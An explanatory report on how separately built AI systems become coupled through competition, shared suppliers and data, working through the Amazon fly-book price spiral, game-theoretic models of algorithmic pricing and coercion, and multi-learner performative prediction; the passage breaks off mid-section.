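# How competition and data sharing make separately built AI systems depend on one another

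## What it means for separately built AI systems to be coupled

Two AI systems are coupled when a change in the behaviour of one changes the behaviour of the other, directly or through a market or a dataset. Most organisations build or buy their systems separately, for their own purposes, but run them where other organisations' systems are already at work. A shop's pricing program reads prices that a rival's program set, and a language model learns from web pages that other companies' models wrote. Systems can be coupled without any agreement between their owners, even when the software is very simple. In one of the best recorded cases, two booksellers' programs each set a price by multiplying the other's price by a fixed number.

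### The book about flies

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 classic on how fruit flies develop, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen worked out why by reloading the page for days (*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen 2011). Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Neither seller's program had an upper limit, so both prices kept rising.

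Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's opening price as well, $2,198,177.95, and from there anyone can work the rounds.

| Round | profnath (0.9983 × bordeebook) | bordeebook (1.270589 × profnath) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 3 | $3,530,663 | $4,486,021 |

Eisen never saw either program and inferred both rules from the posted prices, but they fit those prices closely enough to leave little doubt. The price he noted on the second day, $3,536,675.57, is within a dollar of the figure calculated from the rules. Applying the rules for ten rounds from the starting price gives a figure within $100 of the peak of $23,698,655.93, and January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) dates his observations to the ten days from 8 to 18 April.

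Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they rose 27% a day and doubled in just under three days. Starting from an ordinary price of $135, the prices set by two such programs would pass $23 million in about seven weeks.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. UPI (2011) reported Eisen's guess that an Amazon employee had corrected the prices by hand, while Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, credited profnath with the correction. Anderson also found the price climbing again, to $237.19 by 23 April. Under the old factors, bordeebook's price would have risen from $134.97 to $171.20, $217.15 and then $275.44, without ever being $237.19, so somebody had probably changed a rule or typed in a price in between.

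Each pricing rule makes sense on its own. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. His preferred explanation for bordeebook was that it had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy the book from someone else, so it needed to charge well above the going price. Against a human rival with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and stopped.

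### Loop gain

Control engineers describe such cases as feedback, which Åström and Murray (2008) define in *Feedback Systems* as two or more systems each influencing the other. They call this arrangement a closed loop, which becomes an open loop when a connection is cut. Ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular in a closed loop, they write, so analysts have to study the systems together.

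A loop's gain is the factor by which a disturbance changes in one trip round. If one program multiplies a change by *a* and the other multiplies it by *b*, the loop gain is *g = a × b*, and a disturbance of size *d* becomes *gⁿ × d* after *n* rounds. For the two booksellers, *g* was 1.268. Both of their rules hold at once only when both prices are zero, and any positive price moves further from zero with each round.

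A small change to the rules gives a very different loop. Suppose each of two sellers charges $10 plus half of the rival's price, so that prices are steady when both charge $20. If one seller's price jumps to $24, the rival charges $22, and the first seller then charges $21. Only a quarter of the original $4 change returns, so the loop gain is a quarter and the disturbance dies out. If the gain is negative, prices swing above and below their steady level, and the swings widen if the gain is greater than one in magnitude.

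Coupling is not inherently harmful. Åström and Murray's examples include the liver and pancreas, which together keep blood sugar steady, and the spinning governor that kept steam engines at a constant speed. They also list drawbacks of feedback, including oscillation and runaway behaviour.

### Tight and loose coupling

Loop gain measures how much of a change comes back. The speed of its return matters just as much, because it determines whether anyone has time to intervene. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of technological risk with two dimensions, which he set out in *Normal Accidents*. One is whether a system is tightly or loosely coupled, and the other is complexity, meaning interactions that nobody planned or expected.

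Summaries of Perrow emphasize different aspects of coupling. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, from a US health agency, focuses on time, explaining that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it has begun. SEBoK's *Loose Coupling* (2025), an entry in a systems engineering handbook, describes loose coupling, in which events in different parts can occur independently. Both timing and independence matter for AI systems, so this report uses "tight coupling" to mean that effects pass on so fast or so strongly that little can interrupt them.

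The booksellers' loop was strong but slow. Someone could have broken it on any of the ten days, but nobody looked. In the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in US share prices, people had only minutes to intervene.

Perrow concluded that systems with both tight coupling and high complexity will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree that this combination is dangerous but not that accidents are inevitable. They argue that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity, and that designers can also reduce coupling. In air traffic control, for example, controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The argument is persuasive for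 air traffic, but it assumes that someone has authority over the whole airspace. Two sellers who have never been in contact have no such designer unless the marketplace takes on that role.

### Three channels

Separately built systems affect one another by three main routes.

**Competition** couples two systems when one acts in a market and a rival's system reacts. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a *Financial Times* report on sellers whose software always keeps their prices $1 below their rivals'. When a rival cuts its price by $3, a program with that rule also cuts by $3.

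**Commercial dependence** arises when one system relies on another company's system, or when several rely on the same supplier. Suppose two airlines run their booking assistants on the same developer's language model. If the developer changes the model, both assistants behave differently, even though neither airline has changed anything. When rivals are linked through a common supplier rather than directly, the arrangement is called a hub and spoke. One example, the subject of many lawsuits, is landlords who took rent recommendations from the software company RealPage.

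**Data** is usually the slowest of the three routes. For example, a shopper posts a product review that one company's chatbot wrote, another company collects it from the web, and that company's next model learns from it. Here the review is training data, which developers use to build a system. Runtime data is what a system consults when it makes a decision, such as today's prices or a customer's credit file. Some developers use the data route on purpose through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

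Real cases combine the channels. If Eisen was right about bordeebook, it was both profnath's competitor and its likely customer, and it added its 27% margin because it expected to buy from profnath.

### Terms from game theory and machine learning

An invented example can explain a few terms that economists use to describe coupled decisions. Two shops sell the same product, and each can charge $12 or $10. The table shows one shop's daily profit, and the same figures apply to its rival.

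| | Rival charges $12 | Rival charges $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $12 | $60 | $10 |
| Shop charges $10 | $80 | $40 |

A **best response** is a party's best action given what the others do. Here $10 is the best response to either price, since it earns a shop $80 instead of $60 if the other charges $12, and $40 instead of $10 if the other charges $10. In a **Nash equilibrium**, every party plays a best response to the others. In this game, that means both shops charge $10, although both would earn more if they both charged $12. A **supracompetitive price**, such as $12, is higher than ordinary one-shot competition would produce.

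But shops compete every day, which changes the calculation. Suppose each charges $12 for as long as the other does, and drops to $10 for good after any cut. A shop that undercuts gains $20 on the first day and then loses $20 on every later day. Cutting is therefore unprofitable unless the shop values tomorrow's money at less than half of today's. High prices that rest on such an expectation of retaliation, without any agreement, are called **tacit collusion**. Prices can also be high without it. The price of the fly book was absurdly high, yet neither rule included a penalty for a rival that cut its price.

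In **reinforcement learning**, a program develops its own rule for choosing actions, called its policy (π), by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward such as profit, and shifting towards the actions that earned more. The standard mathematical setting assumes that the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, written P(s′ | s, a), is fixed. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that deployment breaks this assumption. Once other people and programs adapt to the learner's policy, the probabilities depend on π. A pricing program that learns against a fixed rival is looking for the best response to one strategy. If the rival is learning too, each program's best response changes as the other learns. The programs may never settle at an equilibrium, and if several equilibria exist, some may be much worse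 for customers than others.

### When several systems form one interdependent whole

Coupling comes in degrees, and two systems that influence each other only slightly hardly count as one system. Systems form an interdependent whole, in a stricter sense, if nobody can predict the behaviour of any of them without considering the others.

The booksellers pass this test. An analyst who had profnath's complete program and was told that bordeebook charges a steady $134.97 would predict that profnath moves to $134.74 and stays there, and she would be wrong by millions of dollars. Prediction in this test has to mean predicting what happens when something changes, because a trend line through profnath's own past prices would have forecast the next day's price very well from 9 to 18 April, with no knowledge of bordeebook, but would have failed completely on the 19th.

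Two systems are coupled only if each influences the other. A small shop that copies a large chain's prices depends on the chain, but if the chain ignores the shop, an analyst can predict the chain's prices without considering the shop.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a related idea, emergent behaviour, for behaviour of a whole system that can't be deduced from its individual components because it arises from their interaction. The price spiral fits that definition, although the two rules together fully explain it. Trivedi and colleagues make the stronger claim that when adaptive systems share an environment, good performance is an "equilibrium property of the coupled system" and no longer a property of any one of them. They open with a fictional example set in 2027, which illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. Reservation programs make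 phantom bookings to secure tables, restaurants' programs respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants stand empty.

Systems can behave alike without being coupled if they share a common cause. Two umbrella sellers whose programs both raise prices when it rains will have closely matched prices, but if one seller shuts down, the other carries on as before. **Algorithmic monoculture**, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or component so that their errors coincide, often works this way. Ten banks that license one credit model may all refuse the same applicant without any bank's decision having affected another's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two, listing feedback loops under one risk factor and correlated failures under another. The banks would become coupled if the supplier started retraining the credit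 model on all ten banks' decisions, because each bank's decisions would then affect the others' through the model.

The other look-alike is a team of agents that one developer designed to work together. Such a team may be more tightly coupled than any market, but someone can inspect all of it and change any part. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments of language model agents into three tiers by how far one organisation's control extends. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and in the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Failures can then come from interactions outside any single organisation's control. The booksellers' programs were far too simple to count as agents in the paper's sense, but their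 setting resembled the second tier, since both sellers traded under Amazon's rules and Amazon could have intervened.

Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. By the interdependence test, this is a problem because testing a system alone doesn't measure how it behaves as part of an interdependent whole.

### Kinds of evidence

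Experiments are the most direct way to test for coupling, which means seeing what happens to one system when another changes. Researchers can set pricing algorithms or language model agents against one another, alter one, and watch how the others respond. This can establish that an effect is possible, but not how often it happens in real markets. Market studies look for the effect in real prices, for instance by comparing prices before and after firms adopt pricing software. They can estimate the size of the effect, but researchers often have to infer which firms used which program, and they may mistake a common cause for coupling.

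Court records provide evidence of what a supplier's software did with its customers' data and what the customers knew. Because these records come from disputes, an allegation in a complaint is weaker evidence than a finding or an internal document. In training studies, researchers can control the conditions and test whether one model's output changes the next model trained on it. Contracts, terms of service and other commercial documents show who formally depends on whom, but they don't measure any effect.

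Incident investigators reconstruct a particular chain of reactions, as Eisen did from a sequence of posted prices. They can prove that a failure happened and often explain it, but a collection of failures can't show how often loops fail, because nobody writes up the ones that settle down. Arguments about the future concern how far coupling might go as AI systems take on more of the economy. These arguments are only as reliable as their assumptions about how those systems will adapt and who will be able to stop them.

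## How pricing rules that react to each other raise prices in theory

Unlike the two booksellers' rules, most pairs of pricing rules lead to stable prices. In several economic models, customers then pay more than they would if each firm simply posted a price, even though the firms never agree on anything. In some of these models, no firm even retaliates against a price cut.

### Strategic complements

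Prices are **strategic complements** when one firm's price rise makes a rise worthwhile for its rival. If a café raises its prices, some of its customers move to the café next door. With more customers, the second café gains more from a higher margin than it loses in sales, so it raises its prices too, though usually by less. Prices are normally strategic complements in economists' models of similar but not identical products.

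Most of this section uses a small example in which two firms have no costs, and firm *i* sells *qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ + 0.5pⱼ* units when it charges *pᵢ* and its rival charges *pⱼ*. If a firm raises its price by 0.10, it loses 0.10 units of sales, half of which go to the rival.

Firm *i* earns *pᵢ(1 − pᵢ + 0.5pⱼ)*. That profit changes with the firm's own price at the rate *1 − 2pᵢ + 0.5pⱼ*, which is zero at the best price, so the firm's best response is *pᵢ = 0.5 + 0.25pⱼ*. Because the 0.25 is positive, each firm's best price rises with the other's, which makes the prices strategic complements. When both firms choose at the same moment, each price must be the best response to the other, so *p = 0.5 + 0.25p* and both charge 0.667. Each sells 0.667 units and earns 0.444.

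A single owner of both firms would charge more. If both firms charge the same price *p*, each earns *p(1 − 0.5p)*, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when *p* = 1.

### When one firm is faster

Some online retailers change prices within the hour and others only once a week. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) models this difference. Suppose the slow firm sets its price on Monday for the whole week and the fast firm can respond almost at once.

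1. Whatever the slow firm charges, the fast firm's best response is *p_fast = 0.5 + 0.25p_slow*.
2. The slow firm knows this, so it expects to sell *1 − p_slow + 0.5(0.5 + 0.25p_slow)*, which simplifies to *1.25 − 0.875p_slow*.
3. Its profit is *p_slow(1.25 − 0.875p_slow)*. This peaks where *1.25 − 1.75p_slow = 0*, at a price of 0.714.
4. The fast firm responds with 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.714, or 0.679.
5. The slow firm sells 0.625 units and earns 0.446. The fast firm sells 0.679 units and earns 0.460.

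Both prices are above 0.667 and both profits are above 0.444. The cause is in step 2. If the fast firm kept its price fixed, the slow firm would sell 0.10 more units by cutting its price by 0.10. But the fast firm responds with a cut of 0.025, so the slow firm sells only 0.0875 more units. Because price cuts are less rewarding, the slow firm competes less aggressively. The fast firm then slightly undercuts it and gains more.

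If the fast firm's price were certain to stay at 0.679, the slow firm could increase its earnings to 0.448 by dropping its price to 0.670. It doesn't, because the fast firm would respond before most of the week's customers had arrived.

The speed gap need not be extreme to raise prices. Brown and MacKay write α for the share of the slow firm's business that comes after the fast firm has responded. In this example the slow firm's price is *10/(15 − α)*, which rises from 0.667 when α is 0 to 0.714 when α is 1. If customers arrive evenly, and the fast firm updates its price daily while the slow firm updates weekly, α is 6/7 and the slow firm charges 0.707, about 85% of the way from the lowest price to the highest.

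The slow firm's profit would fall from 0.446 to 0.444 if it bought software as fast as its rival's, because both firms would again be choosing prices at the same moment. In a similar example of their own, Brown and MacKay calculate that when both firms are slow, either would pay up to 21% of its profit to become the fast one, and when both are fast, either would pay up to 8% to become slow again. In their model, then, firms that can choose their speed end up with different speeds.

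### When both firms commit to a rule

Pricing software also commits its owner to a rule, at least for a while, because the program keeps applying that rule until somebody rewrites it. A manager who promises to follow a rival's prices can reconsider every day.

If only one firm has such a program, the firm can do no better than to load its best-response rule, and prices are the same as in the example with a fast firm. If both firms load their best-response rules, prices settle at 0.667, and a disturbance dies out quickly because the loop gain is 0.25 × 0.25, or one sixteenth. But either firm could then earn more by switching off its rule and posting a fixed price of 0.714, since the rival's program would respond with 0.679. Two best-response rules are therefore not an equilibrium when firms choose rules instead of prices.

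With other pairs of rules, neither firm can gain by changing its own. If each firm charges 0.40 plus half of its rival's price, both prices settle at 0.80. A firm that charges *p* instead expects its rival to charge *0.4 + 0.5p*, so it expects to sell *1 − p + 0.5(0.4 + 0.5p)*, or *1.2 − 0.75p*. Its profit is highest when *p* is 0.80, so it gains nothing by changing its rule, and each firm earns 0.48.

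Brown and MacKay prove that simple rules of this kind, linear in the rival's price, can support almost any pair of prices, including, in their example, the prices a cartel would choose. They still expect prices above the simultaneous level, because to support lower prices, a firm would have to cut its price when its rival raises its own, which makes little sense when prices are strategic complements. In their simulations, firms tried random changes to their rules and kept the profitable ones, and prices tended to end up high. The booksellers' rules were also linear, but Brown and MacKay point out that they were not an equilibrium.

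This can happen without collusion in the usual sense. The firms make no agreement, and their rules depend only on the rival's current price, not on who cut first. US law has relied mainly on banning secret deals between sellers for more than a century, as Ben Brubaker explains in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), but there is no deal to find here. A regulator without detailed knowledge of demand could hardly tell the "0.40 plus half" rule from a competitive reaction.

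The argument is stronger for speed than for commitment, though, because a fast firm that responds to a slow one is charging the price that earns it the most at that moment. A firm that follows "0.40 plus half" charges 0.80 when its rival does, even though it would earn more in the short run by charging 0.70. The high price therefore lasts only as long as neither owner changes its program.

### Coercing a rival

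*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that a firm with both advantages can raise prices much further. In the model, one firm has a program that responds quickly and stays in place for many periods. Its rival has no program and cares only about profit in the current period. This rules out ordinary tacit collusion, because the threat of retaliation in later periods cannot deter the rival, but a fast program can retaliate within the current period.

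In the running example, the owner of the fast program picks a target price of 1.062 for the slow firm. As long as the slow firm charges that price, the program charges 0.965. If the slow firm charges anything else, the program switches at once to its best response, *0.5 + 0.25p_slow*. The slow firm's best alternative is then to charge 0.714, which earns it 0.446. It earns the same by charging 1.062, so it gains nothing by charging a different price.

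| Arrangement | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same moment | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Slow firm first, fast firm responds | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Coercion, with instant response and full commitment | 1.062 | 0.965 | 0.446 | 0.546 |
| Highest joint profit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

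The fast firm earns more than it would in an evenly split cartel. It pushes its rival's price above the cartel level so that customers who find the rival too expensive buy from it instead. It also has to resist cutting its own price. With the rival at 1.062, a cut to 0.766 would earn it 0.586 this week, but a rival that expected the cut would charge 0.714 from the start. The fast firm's owner therefore gains from being unable, or at least unlikely, to change the program.

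The effect is larger in Brown and MacKay's example, where the products are closer substitutes. Speed alone or commitment alone raises prices by at most 14% over the level when firms set prices simultaneously. Together they raise the program owner's price by 93% and the rival's by 115%, and consumers are worse off than under a cartel.

In this version, the program's owner must know the rival's costs and demand well enough to find the right target, and the rival must understand what will happen if it misses that target. Brown and MacKay relax the second requirement by considering a rival that doesn't know the program exists. The rival tries a price, checks whether profit went up, and moves further in whichever direction raised profit. The program charges a fixed fraction of the rival's price. When the rival tries a lower price, the program's price drops too, so the cut seems to fail and the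 rival concludes that customers care less about price than they do. When the program responds instantly, the rival's price settles at 1.73, compared with 1 under simultaneous pricing and 2 under a cartel. In one simulation with a program that responded more slowly, prices settled after about 20 periods.

An online marketplace could prevent this, because it can decide how often sellers update their prices and which software they use. Brown and MacKay find that its incentive to do so depends on whose gains it values. A marketplace that gives consumers' gains at least as much weight as sellers' profits would allow no speed advantage. One that values only sellers' total profit would give one seller a large advantage, though not the largest possible. One that sells its own products and values only its profit on them would give itself as much speed and commitment as it could.

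### Learning without regret

The firms that write these rules know how customers respond to prices. Many real sellers don't, and use programs that learn by trial. Computer scientists often judge such a program by its **regret**, which Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines as the gap between what the best single fixed choice would have earned and what the program did earn. If the program charged *pₜ* in round *t*, the rival charged *rₜ*, and *u* is profit, then after *T* rounds

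*regret per round = (1/T) × [max over p of Σ u(p, rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ)]*.

In a **no-regret** program, regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does. **Swap regret** is a stricter measure: for each price the program used, it is how much more the program would have earned by charging the best alternative price in the same rounds. In a no-swap-regret program, this gap also shrinks towards zero.

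*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives an example of the difference. Two sellers both charge 1 for nearly half of the rounds, then both charge 3 for the rest. Neither would have earned noticeably more by charging one fixed price throughout, so neither has lasting regret. But one of them would have earned more by charging 2 in the rounds when both charged 3, so that seller's swap regret stays high.

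If both sellers' swap regret vanishes, average prices become competitive. Ordinary no-regret learning does not guarantee this. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that two no-regret sellers can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a market with no limit on what a monopolist would charge. But Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that a large family of no-regret programs, including many common ones, reaches competitive prices when both sellers use one and every customer buys from the cheaper seller.

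The main result is about the case where only one seller learns. Suppose two sellers have no costs, the highest possible price is 1, and each customer buys from the cheaper seller. Competition should drive prices almost to zero. But suppose one seller ignores its rival and picks a price at random each day, with every price between 0 and 1 equally likely.

If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale whenever the random price is higher, which happens with probability *1 − p*. Its expected profit is *p(1 − p)*, so it learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 a round on average. The random seller makes the sale in the half of rounds when its price is below 0.5. Its average price in those rounds is 0.25, so it earns 0.125 a round overall. Customers pay 0.375 on average, and both sellers earn far more than they would by competing.

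Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved only that prices don't fall to zero as the market becomes more competitive, and the level they guaranteed is small. But a better choice of random prices leads customers to pay more. With the best distribution, which they computed numerically, customers paid about 2/e, or 74%, of the monopoly price, and the sellers shared the revenue equally. The random seller charges close to the maximum a little over a third of the time. It spreads its other prices so that the learner would earn the same at any price from about 37% of the maximum upwards. A tiny adjustment near the top then makes the learner prefer a price just below the maximum.

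This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs if the learner is a no-swap-regret algorithm. The learner finds its best response to fixed random prices, and no strategy does noticeably better against such a learner in the long run than a well-chosen fixed distribution of prices. The random seller's program can't be used to threaten the rival, because it doesn't take the rival's prices as input. Only one of the running programs influences the other, so strictly speaking they aren't coupled. The mutual dependence arises because the random seller's owner chooses the price distribution with the learner in mind.

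Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, whose simulated pricing programs learned to punish price cuts, reserve the word for schemes of reward and punishment. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest a broader definition. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects that collusion requires at least two willing parties and that the learner is behaving competitively. This objection seems right, and it places the blame on the seller who chose the random prices, though customers pay the same prices whether or not we call it collusion. Hartline concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulator from a seller who sets prices carelessly.

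The remedy in Hartline's review is to audit each seller's swap regret from price and sales data, leaving the source code private. The learner would pass this audit and the random seller would fail. A known weakness is that the regulator usually can't see costs. In one simulation, high prices passed because they looked like competitive prices for a seller with higher costs.

### Entry, more sellers and buyers with software

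A speed advantage can also raise prices when there are more than two sellers, as in most markets. Economic theory since George Stigler's work in 1964 predicts that collusion is harder with more firms, and laboratory experiments support this, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes. But that prediction concerns firms that cooperate to keep prices high, and a speed advantage works without cooperation. Brown and MacKay's earlier paper includes a market with three firms of different speeds, which would all charge 1 if they chose at the same moment. Working through their responses gives prices of 1.30 for the slowest firm, 1.18 for the middle firm and 1.12 for the fastest. Coercion weakens slowly as rivals are added. In their 2025 paper, prices with ten rivals are still 18% above the level firms would charge if they chose simultaneously.

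Having more sellers does much more to limit prices in markets where the cheapest seller takes every sale. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) starts with *N* pricing programs in an equilibrium that may have high prices. One seller, whose profit is no higher than the median, then switches to no-regret pricing, which the paper uses to represent a person setting prices by hand. The average price falls to at most *(ln N + 1)/N* of the maximum, regardless of how the other programs had kept prices high. This limit is 85% of the maximum with two sellers, 33% with ten and 6% with a hundred. The result assumes that the other programs keep their original strategies. If they can adapt to the switch, prices can stay high with any number of sellers.

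All of these models fix the number of sellers, so we can't use them to tell whether high profits would attract a new seller who brings prices down. The results for larger markets partly answer this, since an entrant is one more seller. Fast repricing might also discourage entry, because an entrant would expect a fast incumbent to undercut it within minutes, but nobody has derived this from these models.

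Judging by the models, software that only helps buyers find the lowest price won't be enough to prevent high prices. In the market with the random seller, every customer already buys from the cheaper seller, and prices are still high. Coercion raises prices by a larger proportion when products are closer substitutes, although it starts from a lower competitive price. A buyer's program that checked the random seller's price every day and bought only on cheap days would be a more serious problem for sellers, because it would make the high prices useless. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that total demand is the same at every price.

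### Possibility, direction and frequency

The models show that high prices can be an equilibrium without an agreement or a threat, but not that many markets work this way. They can also predict whether each firm's price rises or falls. When each firm's best response to a rival's price rise is to raise its own price (strategic complements), a gap in pricing speed raises both prices, but if the rival's best response were a cut, one price would rise and the other would fall.

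Their predictions about how much prices rise are much weaker. In the running example, speed alone raises the slow firm's price by 7%, and coercion raises it by 59%. Which figure is closer depends on how long owners leave their programs in place, which the theory takes as given. When both firms commit to rules, almost any price is possible, so the model alone can't predict the price.

How often such effects occur depends on which pricing programs firms and their rivals use. If every seller uses the learning rule in *Revenue Maximization Under Sequential Price Competition* (2025), prices converge to the competitive equilibrium, but this is not guaranteed when some sellers use a different rule. Much of the experimental work on algorithmic collusion uses Q-learning, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms use it widely to set prices.

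## What happens when learning systems change each other's data

Many AI systems make predictions instead of setting prices, but their predictions can still change the data that developers use to train the next version. Suppose a navigation app recommends a quiet country road to thousands of drivers leaving a concert. If enough of them take it, the road jams and the app's forecast of light traffic is wrong. After retraining on that evening's traffic, the app may favour the main road, which then jams instead. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem **performative prediction** in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research since then.

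Predictions can also help cause the outcomes they predict. A bank that rates a customer as risky may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Sometimes the purpose of a prediction is to change the outcome. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them, and if the help works, the predictions look wrong.

### Stable and optimal models

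Write θ for a model's parameters and *D(θ)* for the data that the world produces once that model is in use. *Risk(θ, D(θ′))* is then the average error of model θ on data produced under model θ′. A model θₛ is **performatively stable** if

*θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ*.

Retraining a stable model on the data it produces gives the same model back. A performatively optimal model minimises *Risk(θ, D(θ))*, so it has the lowest error when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would produce. A developer can check stability by retraining once, but checking optimality is much harder because it requires knowing what would have happened under every other model.

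The simplest case is a learner with one parameter, which it resets each round to the mean of its latest data. Suppose the mean is 1 + *a* × (current parameter), with *a* = 0.3. Starting from 0, the parameter goes to 1, 1.3 and 1.39, and settles at 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. It settles because *a*, the loop gain, is below one.

### Two learners that are each stable alone

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends performative prediction to several learners, each with data that depends on everyone's models. For example, competing navigation apps all observe the same travel times, which depend on the routes they all recommend. Each ride-hailing firm sees only the demand for its own rides, but that demand also depends on rivals' prices. Language models can also learn from each other's output, and their quality can then decline over generations (model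 collapse).

In a **performatively stable equilibrium**, each model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. An example with two learners like the one above shows when retraining leads to this equilibrium. Each learner's data has a mean of 1 + *a* × (its own parameter) + *b* × (its rival's parameter), with *a* = 0.3. Both parameters start at 0, and the learners retrain at the same time.

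| Retraining rounds | Alone | Two learners, *b* = 0.5 | Two learners, *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 3.36 | 6.11 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 4.46 | 15.94 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 4.94 | 57.27 |
| Long run | 1.43 | 5.00 | no limit |

With *b* = 0.5, both learners settle at 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. With *b* = 0.8, each step is 1.1 times as large as the one before, and both parameters grow without limit. Yet either learner would settle if the other stopped retraining. If the rival stayed at 10, for example, the learner would settle at 12.86.

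The difference arises because each learner's changes affect it again through its rival. If one learner's parameter rises by 1 and stays there, the rival's eventually settles *b*/(1 − *a*) higher. The first learner responds to the rival in the same proportion, so a change that passes through the rival and back is multiplied by [*b*/(1 − *a*)]². This factor is 0.51 when *b* is 0.5 and 1.31 when *b* is 0.8.

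Many weak links between learners can have the same effect as one strong link. If each rival adds only 0.1 times its own parameter to a learner's data, the parameters settle at 10 when there are seven learners but never settle when there are nine. A developer who tested any one of the nine alone would find nothing wrong.

Narang and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence. It uses α, how sharply a learner's error curves upwards around its best fit; βᵢ, how strongly a change in learner *i*'s data shifts the slope of its error; and γᵢ, how far that data moves when the models change. If

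*ρ = √[Σ (βᵢγᵢ/α)²]*

is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less. In the two-learner example ρ is √[2(*a*² + *b*²)], or 0.82 when *b* is 0.5 and 1.21 when *b* is 0.8. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At *b* = 0.68, ρ is 1.05, yet retraining still converges slowly, because *a* + *b* is below 1.

### Why a stable equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium

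In a Nash equilibrium, no learner could reduce its error by switching models, taking into account how the switch would change the data. Narang and colleagues write the slope of a learner's expected error as *P + Q*, where *P* is the effect of changing the model while the data stays the same. *Q* is the effect of the resulting change in the data, which ordinary retraining ignores. A stable equilibrium requires *P* = 0 for every learner, while a Nash equilibrium requires *P + Q* = 0.

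The two equilibria coincide in the example above, because a learner that already predicts the mean of its data correctly can't reduce its error by moving that mean. They differ greatly in the previous section's market, where a seller charging *pᵢ* sells *1 − pᵢ + 0.5pⱼ* units. Suppose prices can't exceed 1.50 and each seller picks the price that would have earned the most from the number of units it sold last week. A higher price always looks better, so both sellers end up at 1.50. This is stable because the new data leads to the same choice, but each seller earns only 0.375, compared with 0.444 at the Nash price of 0.667.

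The example shows that a learner needs an estimate of its own influence on the data to reach a Nash equilibrium, although no sensible seller would assume that its sales are fixed. Narang and colleagues design a method that alternates between estimating this influence and improving the model. Their guarantee that the method works requires stricter conditions than the guarantee for plain retraining.

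### From stability to chaos

Learners can also fail to settle without growing forever. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study learners that all predict the same outcome from several features. Each model consists of weights on the features that are never negative and add up to one, so no parameter can run off to infinity. Learner *i* influences the outcome *y* with strength λᵢ:

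*y = (θ⁰ − Σ λᵢθᵢ) · x + noise*.

The minus sign means that predictions move the outcome away from the predicted value, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers elsewhere. In each round, every learner shifts weight towards the features that would have reduced its error, at a speed set by its learning rate η.

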